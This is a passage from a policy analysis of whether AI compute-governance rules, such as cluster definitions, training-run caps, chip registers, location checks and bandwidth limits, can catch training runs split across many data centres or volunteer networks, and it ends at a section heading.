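Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins on members' computers, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Epoch AI multiplies that speed by 100 days to get 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the training runs for GPT-4 and Llama 3. The calculation assumes that the network would stay at its peak for all 100 days and waste no computation. If the peak is the machines' rated speed, a network that used 22% of it, as Pluralis-8B did, would perform less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

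Epoch AI bases the upper end of the range on Bitcoin, whose miners have equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, able to perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in one run. The comparison covers only investment, because mining machines cannot train models. Bitcoin also pays its miners in a currency that people already buy, whereas a training network has to find customers for its model. Investors with $30 billion to spend on AI chips would probably put them in one efficient data centre.

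Epoch AI concludes from the two comparisons that runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that growth could continue for three to six years. But at a growth rate of 20 times a year, runs would become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. Even in the Bitcoin case, volunteer runs would reach their ceiling around the end of 2028, when frontier runs would be about 20 times larger if they kept growing at the December 2025 rate. The case for Epoch AI's main conclusion, that volunteer networks are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, is therefore stronger than its own arithmetic implies.

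For a treaty with low thresholds, the frontier is the wrong comparison. The table applies the same estimates to the proposed run caps.

| Run cap | Date on the 20-times-a-year trend | Network the size of Folding@home | Investment the size of Bitcoin's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | early 2026 | exceeds it | exceeds it |
| 10^25 FLOP | late 2026 | exceeds it only if it sustains half its peak speed | exceeds it |
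| 10^27 FLOP | mid-2028 | does not reach it | exceeds it |

The first date has passed without a published run above the threshold, but Covenant-72B would have needed only about twice as many tokens to cross it. Cluster limits would barely affect a network like Covenant-72B's. INTELLECT-1's sites had eight H100s each, half the strictest proposed limit. A standard Covenant-72B site had eight B200s, or about 20 H100-equivalents, which is slightly above that limit and far below the others.

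A single donor can still provide more computation than a volunteer network. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang gave the computing power for an open model that activates 23 billion of its parameters at a time and will train on 18 trillion tokens. The training will take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the computation of Covenant-72B. Open Athena does not present it as a low-communication run.

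### Companies and states with many data centres

The shortage of chips does not affect an operator that already owns them. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with less than 2% of it in the largest data centre. A state that diverted 10,000 of these, under 0.1% of the total, would have about 30 times as many chips as the Covenant network. At 30% utilisation, the chips would perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If the state spread them over 100 sites of 100 chips each, Epoch AI's rule gives a multiplier of about 2.5, so the model would be about as good as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster. Applying the rule to 100 sites is an extrapolation, but even a loss twice as large would leave the state well above the strictest run cap.

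Unlike a volunteer network, such an operator does not need to recruit contributors, check their updates for cheating or discard surplus work, and it can put the same hardware at every site. Where it can lay fibre, it may not need low-communication methods, since NVIDIA kept over 96% of single-site throughput across 1,000 km with synchronous training. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Cisco and Marvell are developing commercial routers, switching chips and optical links to join AI data centres in different regions.

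Epoch AI expects leading companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres. It notes that Google and Meta study the techniques anyway, since they help with hardware failures and make older chips useful. Law-abiding companies may therefore fully develop the techniques for ordinary commercial reasons.

We can infer almost nothing about treaty-breaking states or companies with many data centres from the growth trend for volunteer networks. Volunteer projects publicise their runs because they need contributors, while a state breaking a treaty would want to keep its run secret. Google's training of a 12-billion-parameter model is the only published low-communication run across distant regions by a company with many data centres, and nobody has publicly tried one at frontier scale.

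## Defining a cluster so that linked sites are counted

Whether a law or treaty applies to a split run depends on whether its drafters count machines or the computation that goes into a model. If they count machines, they must also say which ones belong together. The standard example of a split run, one operator with 20 linked sites of 5,000 H100s each, is enough to compare the existing definitions. At 30% utilisation, the run would reach about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

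### Definitions based on one data centre or a fast network

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the government. The interim definition in the Federal Register (2023) covered a cluster only if its machines were in a single data centre, shared data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

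Each of the operator's sites can perform about 4.9 × 10^18 operations per second, a twentieth of the threshold. Under the order, sites in different places could not form one cluster, so the operator would have had no cluster to report. Even with all its chips in one building, it would not have had to report them. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 100,000 of them reach 9.89 × 10^19, 1% below the threshold.

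That margin depends on which speed figure officials use, and the order did not specify one. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia also advertises doubled speeds for calculations that skip zeros, a feature called sparsity.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the order's reporting quarterly. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) drops the single-data-centre condition and raises the network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also excludes sparsity and counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the 989 trillion figure already does. The department did not explain why it changed the location and network conditions.

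Without the location condition, distant sites can belong to one cluster. The machines need only be "transitively connected", so if site A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three count together. A single modern fibre pair is 170 times faster than the minimum, so a ring of dedicated fibre would join all 20 sites. However, the proposed regulation refers to "data center networking", while the department's summary of the change uses only "networking". The operator could argue that hundreds of kilometres of fibre are not data-centre networking. Even if it lost that argument, its computing speed would be 1% below the threshold at 16-bit precision and about twice the threshold at 8-bit precision, and the proposal does not specify which precision applies.

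The higher network speed makes the definition narrower. A cluster in one building with links of 200 gigabits per second would have met the order's condition but not the proposed one. Google's four-region run used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, so an operator using low-communication training would be far below both speeds and would again be counted as having 20 separate clusters, each a twentieth of the reportable size.

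Neither text is in force. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The Commerce Department had not finalised its rule by November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. No final version appears to have followed. Because the department based the proposal on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a later administration could probably revive it without a new law.

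### A definition with alternative conditions

In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips, or networked cluster, with more computing speed or more chip memory than 16 H100s. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are in the same physical location.
- The links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
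- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The American texts required a cluster to meet every condition, so an operator could avoid coverage by failing one. Under this definition, a cluster would be exempt only if it failed all three. Each of the hypothetical sites is more than 300 times over the size limit, so the operator would have to declare all 20. The last condition would also count them as a single cluster, however slow the links between them.

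The joining conditions hardly matter for sites this large, but they do for sites with fewer than 16 H100-equivalents, which go unregistered unless somebody shows that they work together. An inspector can see that chips share a building, but has to know what the chips are computing to apply the third condition.

The second condition is ambiguous. If the 25 gigabits per second is a sum over all the links, 20 sites with links of 2 gigabits per second each would qualify, as would three servers in different buildings with ordinary 10-gigabit office equipment. In their notes, Scher and colleagues justify the figure by comparing it with internet connections outside data centres, which suggests they meant the speed of a single link. The words "any set of AI chips" have a similar problem, because chips can be a set without being connected. Read literally, the definition would cover all the chips one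 owner holds anywhere.

The draft also forbids states from breaking up or reassigning chips so that a covered cluster no longer meets the definition, and it bans moving small unmonitored sets of chips between sites to defeat monitoring. Similarly, American banks must report large cash deposits, and a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits an offence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to dividing a training run among several cloud companies to stay below reporting thresholds. The draft's ban on splitting covers operators who break up an existing cluster, but an operator who builds small sites from the start can claim an innocent reason, such as a shortage of electricity.

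The agreement is a proposal from a research organisation and has no legal force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

### Rules that count the run

The EU's AI Act takes the other approach. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The article sets no condition on where the training happened or how fast the links were. The operator would pass the threshold after about four days. The Commission can also put a model in this category by its own decision or after an alert from its scientific panel, so a smaller run does not guarantee an exemption.

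The Act is in force. Under the European Commission's published timetable, the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including with fines, from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also sets no condition on where the computers are or how they are connected. The operator would pass the threshold after about 39 days.

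The revoked American order also had a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for models, with no location condition, so the operator would have had to report its run despite having no reportable cluster. But for foreign customers of American cloud companies, the order's interim definition covered a run only if it passed 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the three conditions. A foreign customer who rented the 20 sites would therefore have escaped both tests. A threshold on run size catches split runs only if it doesn't also require the run to take place in one cluster.

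| Rule | What it counts | Result for 20 linked sites of 5,000 H100s | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre | Nothing to report: 20 clusters, each a twentieth of the threshold | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, models | Over 10^26 operations in a run | Reportable after 39 days | Revoked in January 2025 |
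| Commerce Department, clusters | Over 10^20 operations per second on links above 300 gigabits per second | Slow links: nothing to report. Dedicated fibre: 1% too small at 16 bits, twice the threshold at 8 bits | Proposed in 2024, not in force |
| Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100-equivalents in speed or memory | Every site, and all 20 as one cluster | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP in a run | Covered after 4 days | In force |
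| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations in a run | Covered after 39 days | In force |

Rules of this kind count every operation, including those a split run wastes. By Epoch AI's rule, a run with 20 replicas needs about 1.8 times as much computation as a single-cluster run to produce an equally capable model, so the operator's 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a model equivalent to one trained on a single cluster with about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A split run that reaches a run threshold therefore produces a slightly weaker model than a single-cluster run at the same threshold.

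Drafters still have to decide which operations count as training. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run, but do not say whether this covers the computation used to generate traces. A definition that excluded trace generation would have missed four-fifths of the computing power in INTELLECT-2.

Counting the computation used in a training run also puts almost no burden on ordinary users. The European Commission estimates that training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies do it. However, a computation is much harder to find than a chip in a registered building. The European rules cover providers who put models on the market, and a state training a model in secret would not report it.

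### Ceilings and registration triggers

A cluster limit can be a ceiling, above which clusters are illegal, or a trigger, above which the owner must register the cluster or obtain a licence. Splitting a run affects the two differently. *A Narrow Path* proposes a ceiling of 10,000 H100-equivalents and a licensing trigger of 100. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a ceiling of 100,000 and a licensing trigger of 1,000.

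If officials count each site separately, all 20 are below both ceilings and the operator can train its model lawfully. But each site is well above both licensing triggers, so the licensing authority would have all 20 on its list. It could ask why one company owns 20 sites linked by fibre and check what they are doing together. The operator would have to divide its chips among 1,000 sites to avoid a trigger of 100, or 6,250 sites to avoid one of 16. Using 6,250 sites would cut its computing power by a factor of about 5.5, according to Epoch AI's rule extrapolated far beyond any experiment.

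Registration also burdens lawful owners much less than a ceiling would. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and would together spend 5,000 hours a year on reports, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. At the 2025 price quoted by Scher and colleagues, the chips in a cluster at the threshold would cost about $3 billion. A ceiling at the same size would prohibit many lawful activities, such as running existing models for customers, so governments can set the threshold for registration far lower than a ceiling without seriously burdening lawful owners.

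Scher and colleagues use 16 H100-equivalents as a trigger and place no upper limit on clusters inside declared facilities. Owners would register the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections, and states would update the registers at least every 90 days. The draft's ceilings apply to training runs. It prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP and sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement, because many of these are already public and cannot be recalled.

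### Lowering the threshold

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds, using Rahman's 2026 model, that operators can evade thresholds based only on cluster size, though their training becomes less efficient. The most obvious fix is to lower the threshold. A reporting threshold just below 4.9 × 10^18 operations per second, a twentieth of the American figure, would catch each of the operator's sites. The chips at one site cost about $150 million, so this would not affect ordinary users. But the operator could switch to smaller sites, and regulators would have to lower the threshold again.

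Lowering the limit makes unregistered clusters harder to find and affects more people. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 partly because few individuals own that many, but suggest it might have to fall to eight. A limit of eight would cover owners of about $250,000 worth of chips, including many university departments and small companies.

Under the draft, those owners might have to move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as well as fill in forms. Scher and colleagues consider this reasonable because many companies already rent computers this way. It would be a greater burden on a hospital that keeps its machines on site to protect patient records.

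Improving algorithms would also make any fixed limit obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, to give the same protection, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to eight in less than eight months and to one in two and a half years. Barnett quotes estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, at which the limit would have to fall to one in about eight months. This is one reason the draft agreement also restricts research. The agreement would let the head of its technical body change the size limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

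### Counting memory as well as speed

Barnett suggests that capping the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to prevent evasion, and that governments could lower the size limit if it is not. The draft by Scher and colleagues already includes a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, which is enough to hold a complete replica of roughly 100 billion parameters at 32 bits.

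A memory limit prevents owners from choosing chips that have more memory for the same speed. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. An owner could keep 16 H200s unmonitored under a speed limit alone, but only nine with the memory limit added.

The protection is incomplete because operators can store numbers at lower precision or divide a model's layers among sites. Dividing the layers requires much more communication between sites, so the limit would still make evasion harder. It is unknown how much harder, because most published tests of this approach used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

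The memory limit would fall more heavily on owners of consumer equipment. A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory but only about a twelfth of an H100's speed. It would take about 190 of these cards in one place to exceed the speed limit but only 54 to exceed the memory limit, so a large gaming centre could become a covered cluster. Exempting all consumer cards would leave out some AI training, since Pluralis-8B was trained mostly on them. A better exemption would cover machines that have an obvious other use and are not networked for AI work.

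### Removing the location and network conditions

Removing the location condition burdens ordinary users very little if the size threshold stays high. The Commerce Department removed it and still expected no more than 15 companies to report. The network condition is harder to fix. The speeds in these texts, from 25 to 300 gigabits per second, are all above what low-communication training needs, and no link speed separates a split training run from ordinary business traffic. A minimum of 1 gigabit per second, for example, would include a good office connection and still miss some compressed methods.

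Removing the minimum speed makes the definition too broad, because if machines need only be "transitively connected", every computer on the internet belongs to the same cluster. This gives some support to an objection by Mueller, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Mueller regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and argues that nobody could govern it in general without controlling every distributed computing system, which he considers unrealistic at best. The objection is much weaker against a rule that covers only specialised chips and uses something other than connection to decide whose chips to add together.

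### Counting sites under common control

A common-control test would add up all the chips that one party owns, directly or through subsidiaries, wherever they are. It would treat the operator as one holder of 100,000 H100s regardless of the speed of its links. Legislators already use such tests for other purposes. Under SB 53, for example, a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates when determining whether it has the heavier duties that apply to large companies.

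The test must be paired with a lower threshold, because the operator's total would still be 1% below 10^20 16-bit operations per second. The burden would be small at high thresholds. Epoch AI's estimate of 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in December 2025 implies that at most 157 parties could each hold 100,000, and at most 3,140 could each hold 5,000. The true numbers must be much smaller, because a few companies own a large share. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would make the test far more intrusive. A university with one eight-H100 server in each of three departments would exceed it, even if the departments never worked together.

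The company that owns chips may not be the one using them. If the operator rented its 20 sites from 20 cloud companies, each company would own 5,000 H100s and the operator would own none. Kryś and colleagues warn that this kind of splitting would be hard to detect unless cloud companies share information. A common-control rule should therefore also count chips that a party rents or directs, which would require cloud companies to identify their large customers.

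Volunteer networks fall outside this test because each contributor owns and controls its own machines. The "networked to perform workloads together" condition in the draft by Scher and colleagues would include them, but it does not specify who has to register. Making the organisers responsible would work for INTELLECT-1, where Prime Intellect approved the contributors. A fully decentralised network, which Kryś and colleagues describe as a goal that no project had reached by 2025, would have no organiser, so every contributor would have to be responsible.

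## Monitoring chips and workloads when a run can be spread over many sites

Rules based on one party's total chips, or on the total operations in one training run, work only if inspectors can find the chips and learn what they are computing. When a run is split over many sites, inspectors can still add up chip counts across the sites, but each building is smaller and less noticeable, and its records cover only its share of the run.

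*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives inspectors two jobs. They must check that owners are using their chips as declared, and that nobody is using chips without declaring it. The second job includes looking for hidden data centres and for "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". The paper considers only uses of thousands of chips for several months. That scope includes the standard example of 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, but not a run on 53 clusters of 16 H100s, which is enough to reach the strictest proposed run cap.

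| Source of evidence | Works with chips now in use? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Yes | Large buildings and heavy power use, but not chips or runs |
| Chip register | Yes | Number and location of declared chips |
| Location checks | Partly, through software on recent Nvidia chips | Approximate location of each chip |
| Time-limited licences | No | Which chips may operate, and possibly how much they compute |
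| Limits on links between groups of chips | Possible with outside network equipment | Whether a group of chips could join a split run |
| Workload records | Billing records yes, secure counters no | One site's or one company's share of a run |
| Inspections | Yes | Chips present, and one site's share of a run |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | The run itself, if someone who knows of it comes forward |

### Satellite images and power use

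Satellite images show new construction, cooling equipment and power lines, but Scher and Thiergart say they are unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips. Most data centres do not contain them, and AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity data centres used in 2024. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might work if a treaty concerned only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence, whatever the size of the site.

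Existing electricity meters give a rough measure of computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites BLOOM, a 2022 language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A site with 16 H100s would draw about 19 kilowatts, as much as 18 homes. Power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and nobody has published an estimate of how often relying on it would lead to false accusations.

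Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a more optimistic view from Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the RAND paper, and Konstantin Pilz. They estimate that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier training, even when it is spread over several sites, so governments could track these companies' chip purchases. They also expect the sites to remain large and the fibre between them to require visible construction.

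Splitting a run does not weaken the argument about ownership, but the argument about fibre is weaker than it was, because one fibre pair is enough for a model like DeepSeek-V3 and low-communication methods need no dedicated fibre. When the article appeared, the largest model trained with DiLoCo had 10 billion parameters, and the article warned that reinforcement learning might reduce the need for large sites and fibre. The opponents Heim and Pilz have in mind are mainly companies, while Scher and Thiergart assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars, which they think could probably conceal a site of 5,000 chips if it had the chips.

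### Chip registers

A chip register records each chip's identity, owner and location, and owners update it when they sell or move a chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set one up in less than a year, since it needs no new technology. The main difficulty is the millions of chips that companies have already sold without a central record. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make them, so registration could begin at the factory.

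Scher and Thiergart recommend prioritising chip tracking over searching for data centres, because an operator can move its chips among buildings without changing the total. However, a chip register does not identify training runs. The entries for 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each would be the same whether the sites were training one model together, training 20 separate models or answering customers' questions.

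Splitting a run across many sites greatly increases the number of places that inspectors must check. In the easiest case that Scher and Thiergart consider, inspectors would need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centres. If all the world's chips were in sites of 16 H100-equivalents, there would be about 980,000 sites, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the total stock, though chips are actually much more concentrated.

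### Location checks

Location verification tests whether a registered chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a signature made from a secret key unique to it, and the server measures the delay. If the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away, given the speed of light in fibre. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. The method depends on keeping the key secret, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect it well enough against a capable state. In 2024 they estimated that such a system was two to four years away.

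Nvidia already has a simpler version, its free Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on each server collects operating data and sends it to Nvidia. The software works on Hopper chips, including the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Only the two newer generations can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

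Nvidia's system for tracking GPU locations uses communication delays as well as server data and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best.

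That accuracy is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, which is what export controls require. A treaty inspector would also want to know which building the chip is in and which other chips it is working with. Location data cannot show which chips are working together, however accurate it is.

### What American law requires

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring companies to track AI chips. The closest bill is the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check that exported advanced chips have not reached countries such as China. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, in a version that does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off.

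That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location signals and audits at the buyer's site. The text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on random or short-notice visits. Her criticism applies to any inspection system whose visits are predictable.

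The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

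A separate Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by using American chips remotely in third countries (BIS, 2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in export law. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s.

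This rule already deals with splitting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it adds together "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, says this includes digitally linked sites that operate as a unified whole. The test is therefore shared work, with no minimum link speed, so sites in a low-communication run would probably count. But the rule applies only to customers from restricted countries, and it identifies customers with access to many chips, not training runs.

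The rule also creates some of the records a register would need. Exporters are expected to keep evidence of how foreign data centres check their customers. Companies with headquarters in the United States can receive chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence if they report monthly. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These measures concern chips outside the United States, so they would not give a treaty partner a count of the chips inside it.

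### Time-limited chip licences

A time-limited licence would let a chip work only for a set period or amount of computation. A regulator would renew the licence if the owner had followed the rules. One design in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip. Each block checks the licence and subtracts the computation from an allowance. With fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

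No chip now in use has secure metering. H100s have counters for operations and data traffic, but Nvidia designed them to find faults and did not build them to resist tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and another four years to get it into enough chips.

Scher and Thiergart describe a faster approach, in which engineers would place a small secure processor beside each existing chip and seal both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and manufacturing and installation another year. Inspectors would need temporary access to every chip, so the approach depends on a good register of chips. The sources disagree about how secure the hardware must be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues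 that tampering only needs to leave evidence, as with the seals used in nuclear inspections, while Scher and Thiergart want treaty measures to make a violation at least 100 times more costly.

Splitting a run across sites has little effect on the evidence from chips' usage meters. A thousand chips use up the same total allowance whether they are at one site or spread over 50. A meter would not show which chips had trained the same model, but regulators could add up the allowances of all the chips one party controls.

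### Limits on links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods of 128 H100s with only very slow links to anything outside. Unlike the on-chip version that Sastry and colleagues sketched, this one could use separate network equipment. Inspectors and cameras would check the equipment without seeing any code. They estimate that the scheme could be ready in less than two years.

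The proposal relies on the difference between text and gradients. They take Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, as their example:

- Training: a gradient of 6.5 terabits every 6.2 seconds requires about 1 terabit per second.
- Answering users: a pod that reads 40,000 tokens per second, at 17 bits each, needs about 0.7 megabits per second.

Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as text traffic. Scher and Thiergart assume that low-communication methods cut training traffic 10,000-fold, to about 105 megabits per second. They suggest a bandwidth limit of 1 megabit per second, which is enough for text but only about a hundredth of what a run split over many sites would need.

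Later results suggest their assumption was reasonable. Compression like Covenant-72B's, combined with sending updates only every 100 training steps (H = 100), would reduce the traffic about 7,300-fold. At 1 megabit per second, sending one update would take about a day, or as long as 14,000 training steps. That is seven times the longest interval between updates in the original DiLoCo tests.

Splitting a model's layers among the pods does not avoid the problem. Scher and Thiergart calculate that the limit would allow training to process about 12 tokens per second, or about 1,250 if the traffic were compressed a hundredfold. Llama's training processed 2.6 million tokens per second.

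The limit would burden lawful users. Loading the full Llama model would take 75 days, so operators would need scheduled periods of faster access, perhaps once every 48 hours. Images and video might need more bandwidth than the limit allows. The limit is also less effective against reinforcement learning, because generating traces resembles the permitted work of answering users. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this weakness for training that relies on large amounts of generated text. One pod at 30% utilisation would reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten months without exchanging any data, so enforcing the strictest cap on training runs would require smaller pods or another check.

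### Workload records

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes these records as usable now. However, the records do not cover chips that a company runs for itself, or combine one customer's use of several providers. A provider could also track each customer's total chip-hours and raise a warning as the total neared a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code.

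Software can also classify workloads from power use, network traffic and chip activity. In tests on data from an MIT computing centre, such classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Accuracy falls when training is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who are trying to deceive them. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of lawful sites, checking 1,000 of them would produce about 50 false alarms. Splitting runs over more sites would add to these, because inspectors would have more sites to check.

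Even a correct classification shows only that a site is training something. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses, which could reveal links between sites, but they say work on such monitoring is progressing too slowly. Baker and colleagues propose devices that record traffic between chips so that it can be compared confidentially with the work the owner declared, but nobody has yet built a version ready for treaty use.

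The most direct check is to repeat part of the declared work. The owner shares enough information for a mutually trusted data centre to rerun a sample and compare the results. In a split run, each round begins with updates from the other sites, so a complete record from one site should also reveal that the others exist. But the owner would have to share very sensitive code, and the trusted data centre may take years to build.

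Records must also account for nearly all of a state's chip time. A state with a million H100-equivalents at 30% utilisation performs about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP in that period, inspectors would have to account for all but about 4% of this computation, and to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, all but about 0.04%. If every run needed a single large cluster, inspectors could disregard small unexplained amounts at separate sites, but once sites can train together, they have to add those amounts up.

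### Inspections and whistleblowers

Inspectors can visit registered sites, check a random sample of chips against the register, and install cameras or monitored exits to detect anyone removing chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin within a year if states agreed. They see this kind of access as the main substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

Splitting a run across sites makes inspectors more likely to visit part of it. If they visit 50 of 500 registered sites at random, they have a 10% chance of reaching a run at one site, but an 88% chance of reaching at least one of 20 participating sites. However, they may not recognise what they find. Each site in the standard example performs about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, well below a threshold of 10^26, while the whole run performs 2.6 times the threshold. An inspector who looked only at the site's own total would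 not detect this.

People can reveal that separate sites are part of one run, because a researcher on the project may know about all of it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work as three of their six main layers of verification, and consider these the closest to ready. They are unsure how well these methods work, since that depends on how many people are involved in a project and how loyal they are. A split run needs staff at more sites, but local technicians may know little about the model, so it is unclear whether splitting a run makes it more likely to be reported.

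A bill that has passed the US Senate would pay people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and protect them from retaliation, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a report on the Indian news site Mangalorean. The bill still needs approval from the House of Representatives. It covers illegal exports, so a treaty on training would need its own rewards and protections for informants.

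### Stopping a split run

Finding and closing one site may not stop the run, because the other sites in an asynchronous run such as Decoupled DiLoCo can continue without it. Closing one of 20 equal sites would make the run take about 5% longer, and closing ten would double its length. With DiLoCo, each remaining site would also still have a full copy of the model. Pluralis-8B's training continued after hundreds of departures by contributed machines.

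Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about decentralised networks. Someone with a copy of an openly available model still needs specialised computers to run it at scale, and these are usually in a few large data centres where governments can intervene. A fully decentralised network would have no such place and no organiser whom a government could order to stop.

They nevertheless expect the amount of computing power to matter as much as before, because low-communication training changes how operators can arrange chips without reducing the number they need, so they think export controls will remain useful. If a single company operates the run, a government with authority over it could order all its sites to stop. If the company refused, authorities would need a register to find the other sites. Time-limited licences could stop chips at every site without a visit, but only after manufacturers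 or inspectors had fitted the necessary hardware.

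## Choosing between a cap on chips held and a cap on each run

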